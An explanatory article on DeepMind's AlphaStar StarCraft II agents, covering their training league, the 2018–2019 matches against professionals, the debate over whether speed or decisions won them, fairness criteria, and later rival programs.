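Each agent was a neural network with about 70 million adjustable numbers, small enough to run on one desktop graphics card. It received a list of the visible units and their properties, and kept a memory of what it had seen and done earlier in the game. For each action, it chose what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before acting again. Unlike AlphaGo, it didn't search through possible future moves.

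DeepMind produced the agents in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** DeepMind trained a network to copy people's actions in replays that Blizzard had released without the players' names. The resulting agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, which DeepMind considered roughly the level of a player in the gold league, far below a professional.
2. **The league.** Copies of this agent then played one another for 14 days, and training reinforced whatever helped each of them to win. DeepMind regularly froze existing agents and added new ones that branched off from them.
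3. **Selection.** DeepMind picked five agents for each match from the mixture that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit.

The league was necessary because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack might beat a player who builds up the economy first, a strong defence might beat the early attack, and the economic player might beat the defender. A program that trains only against its latest version may learn each strategy in turn and forget how to handle the previous one. AlphaStar's agents therefore kept playing frozen older versions, and played more games against the ones that still beat them.

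DeepMind also gave the agents different goals so that they wouldn't all play alike. One agent's goal might be to beat a particular rival. Another received a reward of 1 for winning, or 2 for winning after building at least one Disruptor, a unit that fires a slow but destructive ball of energy. Because DeepMind started their training with human replays and kept encouraging human-like play, the agents didn't have to discover every sensible strategy by chance.

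Early in the league, quick, risky attacks did well. Other agents learned to stop them, and stronger economies became more common. AlphaStar often built more workers than people usually do. The first 16 workers at a base mine minerals at full efficiency, and each one after that adds less, up to a limit of 24. Professionals usually expand to a second base before reaching that limit. Irpan points out that the extra workers delay the expansion but make it easier to survive a raid that kills some of them.

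The agents that trained longest played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft II. Vinyals estimated that this came to about ten million games, at ten minutes each.

For the final selection, DeepMind drew five different agents from the league's Nash distribution, a game-theoretic mixture that is as hard to exploit as random choices in rock-paper-scissors. The mixture gave more weight to the better agents.

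TLO and MaNa never met the same agent twice in December, because a mixture of agents is hard to exploit only while the opponent doesn't know which one is coming. If MaNa had found a weakness in one agent, he couldn't have counted on the next one having it. Professionals vary their strategies too, but their opponents can look for habits in years of recorded games. MaNa had no AlphaStar games to study, and said afterwards that its biggest advantage was his lack of information about it. Kramnik, by contrast, had eight weeks with Deep Fritz before their 2006 match.

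### The games in December

AlphaStar beat TLO in several ways. According to notes gwern posted during the broadcast, it won the first game by attacking from a single base after surviving raids on its workers. It won the second with Carriers, large and expensive warships, and the third with an enormous number of Disruptors. TLO said he had made many mistakes because he wasn't a Protoss player.

MaNa was more comfortable, but AlphaStar still surprised him. In the first game, it forced its way up the ramp into his base. He had felt safe at the top because attacking up a ramp is so risky that he didn't expect anyone to try it. In the second, AlphaStar used a flying unit to lift some of his army into the air, where those units couldn't fight, while it destroyed the rest. In the fifth, it put some of its military buildings close to his base, and MaNa said he had no idea what was going on.

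The fourth game was the most controversial. AlphaStar built its army around Stalkers, walking units that shoot from a distance. Stalkers are useful early in the game, but Immortals, which are slower and much tougher, normally counter them. MaNa had built Immortals, so a human in AlphaStar's position would have expected to lose a straightforward fight.

AlphaStar split its Stalkers into three groups that surrounded MaNa's army, and all three kept running in, firing and retreating at the same time. If MaNa's units chased one group, they exposed themselves to the others. Stalkers can also "blink", or jump a short distance instantly, so AlphaStar could pull them out of danger and bring them back into the fight moments later. It decided the game by wearing down MaNa's Immortals until none were left.

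The battle spread across about three screens. A person controlling the Stalkers would have had to jump between the groups with the camera and find the right units in each one, leaving the other two groups unattended. The raw interface removed most of that work. Irpan admired AlphaStar's judgement about when to advance and retreat, but found it hard to see how MaNa had a chance against such good control.

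### The live game

DeepMind used a new agent for the eleventh game. It could see details and give orders only within a movable camera view, and it had to use actions to move the view. It still received a list of units instead of the picture on the screen, and it still didn't need a mouse.

The new agent had also trained for only seven days. GamesBeat reported that it had played the equivalent of about 20 years, compared with up to 200 for the earlier agents. Even so, on DeepMind's internal leaderboard it came close to a raw-interface agent trained at the same time.

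MaNa had changed his approach too. In December, whenever he saw that AlphaStar had many buildings for producing basic units, he feared an immediate all-out attack, so he spent too much on defence and neglected his economy. He now understood that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept its economy running while it attacked. He also copied its habit of building extra workers.

AlphaStar took an early lead by raiding MaNa's workers with Oracles, which are fast flying units. It soon had three bases to his two and a larger income. MaNa then loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and sent them to attack AlphaStar's base from behind.

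AlphaStar turned its whole army round to deal with MaNa's Immortals. MaNa picked them up in his transport and flew out of sight, and the army set off again. He repeated this several times, and AlphaStar made the same mistake each time. It could have left a few Stalkers at home or built a Phoenix to chase down the transport, but it kept making Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units.

While AlphaStar's army marched back and forth, MaNa built more Immortals and improved their weapons. He tracked the army with an Observer of his own. According to Synced, a commentator remarked that AlphaStar either didn't know or didn't care that the Observer was there. When MaNa attacked with his full army, AlphaStar still had mostly basic units and seemed unable to decide whether to fight. MaNa broke through and won.

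Korzekwa suggests three possible reasons for the loss:

- The agent couldn't cope with the camera.
- It hadn't trained for long enough.
- The December agents had the same kind of weakness, but MaNa hadn't yet found it.

Korzekwa thinks the first two were probably the main ones. The live agent seemed less likely to split its army than the earlier ones, perhaps because it could no longer see both halves at once. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that beat TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa. But that comparison may understate the live agent's strength, because it spent its week of training playing against a league that was already strong.

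The third reason deserves more weight than Korzekwa gives it. AlphaStar's army came back every time, so it evidently detected the transport, and poor vision can't be the whole explanation. TLO also said on Reddit that the agents would often pull back much of their army to deal with a small raid. He was talking about the agents in general, including those that could see the whole map. In December, however, neither player had built a game around this weakness. Silver said it was hard to know whether the camera, the shorter training or something else was to blame, and a single game isn't enough to tell.

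## Did AlphaStar win by better decisions or by speed?

AlphaStar probably needed both speed and good decisions to win. It controlled its units in battle faster and more precisely than professionals do, but much faster programs had lost to amateurs, so its decisions must have been good too. DeepMind's evidence doesn't support its January 2019 claim that AlphaStar won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

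### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind reasoned by elimination:

- AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, fewer than either opponent, so it didn't win by acting faster.
- It took 350 milliseconds on average to respond, so it didn't win by reacting faster.
- A version that had to move a camera did almost as well in internal tests as one with the raw interface, so seeing the whole map didn't explain the wins either.

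DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won by better decisions because it had ruled out other explanations, but it hadn't ruled out precision. AlphaStar gave an order by specifying a unit and a point on the map, so it couldn't click beside its target or select the wrong unit in a crowd, while a person has to aim a mouse at moving units. DeepMind acknowledged in the same announcement that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise", but ignored this in its conclusion.

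### Why average speed misleads

StarCraft players often act fastest when little is happening. In his second game against AlphaStar, MaNa's highest speed over five seconds was 615 actions per minute. He reached it early on, while switching back and forth between his workers and the building that makes them, without giving orders to either. Korzekwa suggests MaNa may have been warming up his fingers.

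AlphaStar's highest speed in that game was only 495 APM, but it came in the battle that probably decided the result. In those few seconds AlphaStar moved its army into MaNa's base, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable defenders and lifted others into the air, while keeping production going at home. Over the whole game it averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270. (Both figures are below DeepMind's averages, which cover more games and may count actions differently.)

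A made-up minute of play shows how a program can have a much lower average and still be faster when it matters:

| | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds of battle | 42 actions (500 APM) | 25 actions (300 APM) |
| 55 quiet seconds | 183 actions (200 APM) | 367 actions (400 APM) |
| Whole minute | 225 actions | 392 actions |

On average, the program acts 43% less often than the person, but in battle it acts two-thirds more often. Its action rate in this minute would also have been within all of DeepMind's speed caps.

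DeepMind based those caps on statistics about human players, but people reach 600 APM largely by repeating commands and switching between groups of units. A program that can make every command useful can do far more within the same cap. AlphaStar could also, in principle, have used its five-second allowance of 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM. Irpan suggested adding a one-second limit.

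On 29 January 2019, DeepMind admitted in a clarification that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both human players'. A burst at the right moment can win a battle, so the admission removes most of the support for DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar did not win by clicking faster. DeepMind left that claim unchanged.

### How fast was AlphaStar in battle?

Korzekwa made the most careful comparison. He asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name fast players, then collected 51 tournament replays that each featured at least one of them. He used only 15, because some were too old to open, others repeated a player, match-up or map, and he stopped once he had what seemed to be enough data. For each player, he recorded the three highest five-second speeds in the game and noted whether the player was fighting at the time. He then added two to four more five-second stretches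 of combat. He examined the five December games between AlphaStar and MaNa in a similar way.

| Speed over five seconds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, usual peaks outside combat | 550–600 |
| Professionals, usual peaks in combat | 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak by a professional who won | 215 |
| AlphaStar, lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 |

AlphaStar reached nearly 500 APM in each of its five wins over MaNa, or about 40 actions in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 for a professional in combat. Korzekwa found 14 times when it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of fighting, and six when it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. A few professionals had unusually high combat peaks, but these seemed to include repeated commands or orders to their bases. Without those, he couldn't say with confidence that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 APM.

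Korzekwa lists several possible sources of error:

- The Reddit users may have overlooked players who are especially fast in combat.
- He judged by eye whether a player was mostly fighting.
- The software that measured speed seemed to be a few seconds out of step with the game, which matters when each measurement covers only five seconds.
- The five-second window was itself somewhat arbitrary.
- The software left out some actions, including camera movements, and he didn't check exactly which.

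Missing a player who is very fast in combat would make people look slower than they are, but counting orders to a base as combat makes them look faster. The gap is probably too wide for these errors to explain, although 15 replays can't establish the limit of human speed.

It is less certain whether all of AlphaStar's clicks were useful. Vinyals said after the broadcast that the agents often repeated movement orders, which they had learned to do from human replays. Korzekwa saw no such repetition when the click rate peaked in combat. They could both be right if most of AlphaStar's wasted clicks came in quieter periods, as people's do.

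Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. The measurements support the first conclusion better than the second, because they don't show how fast AlphaStar needed to play. It might have won some of those games at 350 APM. MaNa's view was closer to Korzekwa's. When asked the day after the broadcast whether decisions or mechanics had won the games, he chose mechanics, because there had not been many crucial decisions to make.

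In smaller fights, precision may have mattered more than speed. One contributor to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought that when AlphaStar had only six to ten units, it used about as many actions as its opponent but made better clicks.

### Pietikäinen's accusation

The best-known critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, argued in an article that DeepMind had failed to keep AlphaStar within human limits and most likely knew it. The website Boing Boing summarised the article and agreed that DeepMind had made false claims about AlphaStar's speed, but thought the company might not have realised they were wrong.

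Korzekwa's figures are a better guide to the speed gap between AlphaStar and humans than Pietikäinen's, which make it look larger. As *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises Pietikäinen's figures, AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second, while the fastest person can't stay above 500 for more than a second or two. But 1,000 APM for five seconds would be 83 actions, and DeepMind's software allowed only 50 in that time. The 1,000 APM figure most likely came from the game's own counter, which counts some commands more than once. The human limit is also too low unless it leaves out repeated commands, since Serral kept up 600 APM for ten seconds counting those.

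Pietikäinen also had a theory about how the problem arose:

1. AlphaStar first learned by copying people, including their habit of clicking repeatedly for no purpose.
2. Under a strict cap, these useless clicks used up so much of its allowance that it couldn't learn properly.
3. DeepMind therefore had to allow more clicks.
4. AlphaStar then learned to use the extra clicks in battle, at a speed no person could match.

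Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion objected that useless clicks don't help AlphaStar win, so the more it wasted, the fairer the match was. The theory works only if AlphaStar later turned its wasted clicks into useful ones and DeepMind didn't then lower the cap. That could have happened, but nobody has shown that it did. DeepMind also tightened the limits later in 2019, which counts against Pietikäinen's suspicion that it couldn't.

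The accusation that DeepMind knew its comparison of average speeds was misleading is hard to settle. DeepMind had consulted TLO about the caps, and it released the replays that let critics measure AlphaStar's bursts, which would be odd if it was trying to hide them. But Irpan notes that Vinyals was once Spain's best player of the original StarCraft. Someone with that background should have seen that the comparison would mislead people who didn't know the game.

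### Reactions and the camera

A person in a battle has to notice something before reacting to it, often while looking somewhere else. A program that checks every visible unit each time it receives data from the game doesn't have this problem, so it can have an advantage even when its average delay of 350 milliseconds makes it seem as slow as a human.

Irpan gives an example from Dota 2, a team battle game for which the AI company OpenAI had built bots. OpenAI said the bots took 250 milliseconds to react, within human limits. One of their human opponents chose a character called Axe, planning to jump next to enemies and trap them. Every time Axe came into range, the bots disabled him immediately, so the plan failed. A person might manage that once or twice, but not consistently.

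The raw interface had a similar effect in StarCraft II. It gave AlphaStar the exact health and position of every visible unit without having to select them or look for them. Irpan thinks this probably made it easier to fire just enough shots to kill each target and move on to the next. The interface also reduced the number of actions AlphaStar needed. According to Vinyals, a game took about 1,000 actions without camera movements and two or three times as many with them.

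DeepMind's internal test is better evidence than its averages because it compared two agents that differed mainly in how they saw the game. DeepMind estimated both at over 7000 MMR after seven days of training, which suggests that AlphaStar could learn to use a camera without losing much strength.

But DeepMind rated the two agents by their results against other AlphaStar agents, which may not have known how to exploit a player who can look at only one place at a time. MaNa did find a weakness to exploit in the live game, although DeepMind's estimates put the camera agent at least level with the agents that had beaten him 5–0. The camera agent also kept its speed and perfect aim, so the test couldn't show whether speed and aim had won the December games.

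### Is speed part of the skill?

A former semi-professional StarCraft player who replied to Korzekwa on LessWrong thought the whole argument about APM was misguided. The player argued that people can click much faster than they do in battle, as MaNa's bursts between control groups show, but are slowed by working out what to do, which takes a beginner seconds and a professional milliseconds. On this view, AlphaStar was better than MaNa at deciding quickly, the same skill that makes professionals better than amateurs.

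This is partly right. David Choi of DeepMind, who worked on AlphaStar's interface, wrote in a 2020 thesis that earlier StarCraft programs had failed to beat even strong casual players, although some issued tens of thousands of distinct actions per minute. Speed helps little if a program attacks at the wrong time or saves the wrong units.

But MaNa reached his highest speeds by alternating between two groups, which requires no aiming, so those speeds don't show that he could have made 40 accurate clicks in five seconds if he had known where to click. Physical limits probably held him back as well.

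Fast thinking and good thinking are also different things to test. A contributor to *Did AlphaStar just click faster* compared AlphaStar's achievement to mastering blitz chess, where time pressure hurts people more than computers, and proposed playing StarCraft at a tenth of its normal speed. Choi similarly argues that chess with no time limit becomes a simpler problem of brute-force search, while chess with a microsecond per move mostly tests how efficient the program's code is.

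Speed also affects which decisions are good. Building Stalkers against MaNa's Immortals made sense for AlphaStar only because of its micro. Another reply to Korzekwa argued that superhuman micro makes StarCraft II a simpler game, because the game isn't balanced for it. A program that can win through micro has less reason to scout or adapt to its opponent, and the need for those abilities had attracted AI researchers to StarCraft.

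The semi-professional also objected that critics could respond to any limit by demanding another. If DeepMind limited AlphaStar to human APM, they could complain about its perfect aim. If DeepMind gave it a simulated mouse, they could complain that people can't take in the whole screen at once.

A useful limit doesn't have to match human ability exactly. Korzekwa points out that professionals can win without exceeding 215 APM in combat, so a cap around that level would be reasonable. If AlphaStar beat top professionals with that cap, a camera and some aiming error, it would be very hard to attribute the wins to speed. A loss would be less informative, because the limits might have been too strict.

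### What would a fair match be?

The same arguments come up in other games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes seven kinds of fairness between people and programs. The right-hand column shows how each applies to AlphaStar's December games against MaNa.

| Kind of fairness | What it compares | AlphaStar and MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | AlphaStar saw all visible units at once |
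| Output | Available actions, speed, reactions and precision | AlphaStar had speed caps but perfect aim |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Up to 200 years of games for AlphaStar |
| Knowledge | Access to information that others have compiled | AlphaStar learned from human replays, but MaNa had none of AlphaStar's |
| Compute | Processing power | No agreed way to compare a brain with a graphics card |
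| Psychological | Effects of fear, fatigue and other states | Only MaNa could get tired or nervous |
| Common sense | Useful knowledge from outside the game | Only MaNa had any |

In contests between people, organisers usually regulate input and output, for example with weight classes and bans on some drugs. They treat most other differences as part of a player's skill. People praise a player who calculates further ahead or stays calmer, but they may find the same advantage unfair in a machine.

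Canaan and colleagues argue that complete fairness is impossible unless the program is practically a flesh-and-blood human. Giving the human player the program's advantages doesn't solve the problem either. If the player may use the program's tables and search, there is no obvious place to stop before the program is choosing the moves for both sides.

Luckily, a match doesn't need to be fair in every way to be informative. In Go, a person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board for it, and a robot arm would not have made the match any fairer, because moving the stones isn't what makes Go difficult. In StarCraft II, handling the units is a large part of the difficulty. The parity that matters also depends on what people want to conclude from the result:

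- **A program can beat professionals.** This needs no parity, only clearly stated terms. AlphaStar showed that it could beat MaNa on the terms of December 2018. Irpan points out that before then, nobody knew whether a bot could beat a professional even with unlimited APM.
- **It makes better decisions.** This needs similar perception, speed, reactions and precision on both sides. Equal training isn't necessary, since a player who decides better because of more practice still decides better.
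- **People can learn from its strategies.** They need to be able to carry them out. MaNa could copy AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers, but not its control of three groups of Stalkers at once.
- **It learns as efficiently as a person.** This needs equal experience, and AlphaStar was nowhere near it. Someone who played eight hours a day for ten years would have about 3.3 years of play, a sixtieth of what the longest-trained agents had.
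- **It could replace people at some task.** Here cost matters more than parity. Canaan and colleagues note that superhuman performance is of little practical use if running the program costs several times as much as hiring someone. Superhuman speed, on the other hand, might be exactly what a buyer wants.
- **It has human-level intelligence in general.** Canaan and colleagues think that no result in a single game can show this.

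The differences in perception and control matter a great deal to DeepMind's claim, which was about decisions, but much less to the achievement itself. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young was happy with AlphaStar and even with terms that favoured it, but objected to DeepMind making those terms sound human. Irpan thinks viewers would have accepted thousands of actions per minute if DeepMind had never suggested that AlphaStar played within human limits.

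Scientific American reported that DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before it played the public, to make those games fairer. This time a professional player approved the limits, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

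## What did AlphaStar achieve under stricter limits in 2019?

In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level on the public StarCraft II ladder with all three races, under tighter limits on its speed and vision than in December 2018. It won 61 of its last 90 ladder games, which put it among the strongest few hundred players in Europe but not above the best professionals.

### The new limits

TLO, the professional who approved the limits, had lost 5–0 to AlphaStar in December. He had also advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so his approval wasn't independent. He wrote that AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman, and that it sometimes missed something when he did several things at once.

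| Term | December 2018 | Ladder test, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap over five seconds | 50 actions | 22 actions, not counting duplicates |
| View | Every visible unit in full | Enemy units in full only inside a movable camera view |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | About 110 ms of processing, plus waits averaging 370 ms |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, as and against |
| Maps | One | Four |

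Vinyals and colleagues were more careful about fairness than DeepMind had been in January. They acknowledged that people don't agree on what makes a real-time match between a person and a program fair, and they worked out the conditions with professional players and Blizzard staff.

The speed cap comes to 264 actions a minute, including camera movements. But it is looser than it sounds, because a single AlphaStar action can select some units, give them an order and choose the target, which a person does in separate steps. DeepMind says in a footnote that one such action can add up to three to the game's own count of actions per minute (APM). In principle, AlphaStar could therefore have reached 792 APM by the game's count.

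In practice, AlphaStar was slower than that. The table compares the effective APM of AlphaStar and human ladder players, as the game measured it. The peak is the level each stayed below for 99.9% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, peak | People, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

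AlphaStar's average effective APM, which leaves out wasted actions, was slightly higher than people's. Its ordinary APM was lower with every race, but it wasted fewer actions. Its peaks were well below theirs, which Vinyals and colleagues cite as a sign that the cap worked. However, like DeepMind's figures in January, the comparison doesn't separate battles from quieter periods, so AlphaStar may still have been faster than people in battles.

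As in December, AlphaStar chose how long to wait before looking at the game again. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, an event at a random moment would, on average, go unseen for 185 milliseconds and get a response after about 295. Uneven waits make the average response slower, because an event is more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one. If half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average response would take about 394 milliseconds.

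### Advantages that remained

The camera view hid a good deal. For an enemy unit outside it, AlphaStar learned only the position and the owner, much as a person does from a dot on the overview map. It couldn't detect a cloaked unit outside the view at all. But it still had several advantages over a person:

- It could select any group of its own units anywhere on the map, while people have to set up groups in advance or find the units on screen.
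- It received exact data that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades and how soon that unit could fire again.
- It could see units hidden behind others.
- It could aim more accurately than people at places outside the camera view.
- It didn't have to use a mouse.

Inside the camera view, AlphaStar aimed less accurately than people because it had to choose points from a grid of 256 by 256 squares covering the whole map. Vinyals and colleagues thought AlphaStar made little use of its extra abilities because its training had kept it close to human play. Their evidence is TLO's statement, an impression rather than a measurement.

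### Training against exploiters

DeepMind also trained AlphaStar in a new league, with three main agents, one for each race, and nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses. Three of the exploiters played against the current main agents, while the other six looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen versions for the agents to play against.

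In about half its games, a main agent met an earlier version from the league, and as before it met the difficult ones more often. DeepMind gave each opponent a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly to favour difficult ones. Suppose p is 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An agent trained this way can't raise its win rate by beating the same weak opponents over and over.

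### The anonymous ladder test

With Blizzard's permission, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the European ladder under anonymous accounts. It played only people who had agreed to take part in the experiment, as most players had, but they weren't told when they were facing it. AlphaStar wasn't given its opponents' identities either. The ladder chose the opponents and picked the maps from the four still in use that AlphaStar had trained on. Blizzard had replaced some of the other maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind didn't retrain AlphaStar for the new ones. Playing only four maps wasn't much of an advantage, because people on the ladder could also limit themselves to four.

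DeepMind tested three versions. The first had only learned to imitate people, and its average rating of 3,699 placed it above 84% of players. The second had trained in the league for 27 days. It lost its anonymity after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped the test while its rating was still rising. DeepMind spread the final version's games over several accounts to make it harder to recognise.

The final version played 30 games with each race:

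| Race | Rating (MMR) | Wins | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

This is the basis for DeepMind's statement that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 63 were above AlphaStar's Protoss agent, 126 above its Terran agent and 216 above its Zerg agent. Grandmaster had 200 places, so the Zerg agent was close to the cutoff.

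### What the ratings mean

DeepMind calculated the ratings from a formula that Blizzard supplied. For a player rated r against an opponent rated r′, the chance of winning is

P = Φ((r − r′)/568)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. DeepMind then chose the rating that made AlphaStar's actual results most likely. As a check, it applied the method to TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, against an average of 6,336 on the ladder.

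AlphaStar's Protoss, rated 6,275, would win about 35% of its games against an opponent rated 6,500. The rating difference of −225, divided by 568, is −0.396, and about 35% of the normal curve lies below that value. It would win about 23% of best-of-five matches against the same opponent.

| Opponent's rating | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 69% | 53% | 39% |
| 6,500 | 35% | 21% | 12% |
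| 7,000 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Even against TLO, AlphaStar's Protoss would have had only a 46% chance of winning each game. Grandmaster is therefore a very high standard, but the league includes the very best players, and some of its members would have beaten AlphaStar most of the time.

The ratings are also imprecise. With only 30 games for each race, the standard error is roughly 150 points. The results against particular races are even less reliable. For example, AlphaStar's Zerg rating of 6,500 against other Zerg players came from six games.

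Scientific American reported that AlphaStar often played professionals on the ladder but couldn't beat the best player in the world. David Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called it the strongest program yet but said it wasn't close to world-champion level. In the LessWrong discussion *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a reader who watched all its games against grandmasters put its average win rate at 55.25%.

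### Weaknesses the ladder test could miss

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure whether an opponent could learn to exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Players who lost to it on the ladder didn't know whom they had faced and couldn't request a rematch. This is a sensible way to measure a program's strength against a typical opponent, but MaNa had beaten AlphaStar in January using what he had learned from five losses.

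The replays contain signs that people could have done the same to the 2019 version. Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that grandmasters easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds gun emplacements next to the opponent's base early in the game. DeepMind had anticipated this threat and included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies it used to test AlphaStar's robustness during training.

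Part of the trouble was that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at most other things, though it did check for some important buildings early in the game. Vinyals and TLO explained this on a StarCraft talk show, according to a LessWrong contributor's summary. AlphaStar also placed its buildings badly. In one game, the 27-day version walled in its own new units. A Terran player can lift buildings into the air to let units out, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the buildings, then started rebuilding it before the units had left.

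MaNa said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who also advised DeepMind, was more struck by its originality and wondered how much of the game professionals had really explored. Professionals didn't adopt all of its ideas, though. By the end of 2020, about 1,000 games had been played in Korea's main league since AlphaStar demonstrated its habit of building extra workers to guard against raids, but a LessWrong contributor knew of none in which a player had copied it.

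### What changed when DeepMind varied the limits

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different speed caps and compared how well they did against a fixed set of other AlphaStar agents. These experiments used only Protoss against Protoss games on one map, and the training league had no exploiters. Training was much shorter, equivalent to a little over two days at the speed of the main run. The ratings below are on a scale where a program that does nothing scores zero, which is separate from the ladder's scale.

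| Speed cap | Actions per five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| Normal | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap on actions made almost no difference to AlphaStar's strength. Even at a quarter of the normal cap (about one action a second), the agent was far stronger than the game's built-in Elite opponent, which scored 603. These results are much better evidence for AlphaStar's decision-making than anything DeepMind offered in the January dispute over speed. They don't settle that dispute, because the December agents had a different interface and MaNa was not one of the test opponents.

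Raising the cap lowered the rating by 129 points, enough for the agent to lose roughly 60% of games against the normal version. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may spend its training refining its control of units in battle, or micro, instead of learning a variety of strategies. This fits the argument that superhuman micro makes StarCraft II a simpler game. But the faster agents might have caught up with longer training, and a person might have found their micro harder to handle than other agents did.

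Agents that had only learned to imitate people beat the Elite opponent in 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it. The camera therefore more than tripled the share of games they failed to win. DeepMind didn't report how much it affected the fully trained agents.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. An agent trained without them scored 149, worse than the built-in Very Easy opponent, which scored 418. An agent that started by imitating people but could then drift away from human play reached 1,020. Encouraging it to stay close to human play and follow human opening strategies raised its score to 1,540. In StarCraft II, an agent that starts from random play has to make thousands of sensible choices before it finds out whether it has won.

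Adding the exploiters also helped. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824 when DeepMind included both kinds.

### Serral at BlizzCon

Serral, the 2018 world champion, lost 4–1 to a newer version of AlphaStar at Blizzard's convention, BlizzCon, in November 2019. The conditions were informal, although the result is sometimes cited as proof that AlphaStar could beat the best. Blizzard had set up computers in its arcade so that visitors could play AlphaStar under the camera-view and 22-action limits (Mamiit, 2019, *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*). According to one LessWrong contributor, Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment.

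AlphaStar played Protoss, its best race, in three of the five games. The LessWrong user who started the discussion watched all five and thought two of its four wins were very narrow. As Protoss, it won by building an excellent economy and controlling several Disruptors at once, which is extremely hard for a person during a battle. It won its one game as Zerg with an early attack that Serral could probably have stopped by playing more safely. It lost as Terran because it kept building units suited to an early fight after Serral had moved on to stronger ones.

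Five games are weak evidence of which player was better. If they were equally strong, AlphaStar would still win at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Another player at the same event, a streamer who also had no warm-up, reportedly beat AlphaStar 7–3 and seemed to have figured out how to beat it by the end. Serral's loss shows that AlphaStar could beat a world champion in individual games under roughly human limits. A proper match, with time for the human player to study AlphaStar's replays, would have been a much better test, but DeepMind never arranged one. It considered the StarCraft II challenge complete, and David Silver said the lab "may rest at this point".

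### Later programs

Other groups tried to match AlphaStar with much less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent that played competitively against people ranked Master and Grandmaster. Another agent, StarCraft Commander, performed about as well as professionals, but Huang and colleagues point out that it had no APM limit and acted far faster than people. DI-star, an open-source agent that plays Zerg, can run on a home computer, so people can practise against it as chess players do against Stockfish.

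Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tried to fix AlphaStar's vulnerability to unusual strategies by making two main changes in their own agent, ROA-Star. Some of its exploiters had to practise particular strategies that already worked well or that the main agent had neglected. ROA-Star also learned to predict what its opponent was building out of sight, and earned a reward when scouting made the prediction more accurate.

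ROA-Star's developers compared it with their own copy of AlphaStar after training each for ten days, then tested both against every agent from the two leagues. Against its hardest opponent, ROA-Star won 44% of games and the AlphaStar copy won 1%. The original AlphaStar trained for longer and with more computing power, so it may have been less fragile than the copy.

ROA-Star then played professionals, after 50 days of training. All the games were Protoss against Protoss.

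| Opponent | World rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's result |
|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | Won 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | Drew 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | Won 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | Drew 10–10 |

The three longer series are more informative than any of DeepMind's tests, because Huang and colleagues encouraged the players to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star was ahead early in each series, but its win rate fell as the players got to know it. No player found a strategy that beat it every time. Winning 32 of 60 games against players outside the top ten is professional level at best, although Huang and colleagues call ROA-Star superhuman. They also tested it in only one match-up and on one map.

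These 2023 results may still be the strongest evidence from matches against professionals. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats AlphaStar as the milestone in StarCraft II. As of December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a program reliably beating the best professionals with all three races under human-like limits. The company that came closest stopped trying in 2019, so the lack of such a case doesn't mean today's AI couldn't do it.

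## Did StarCraft change its rules because of AI?

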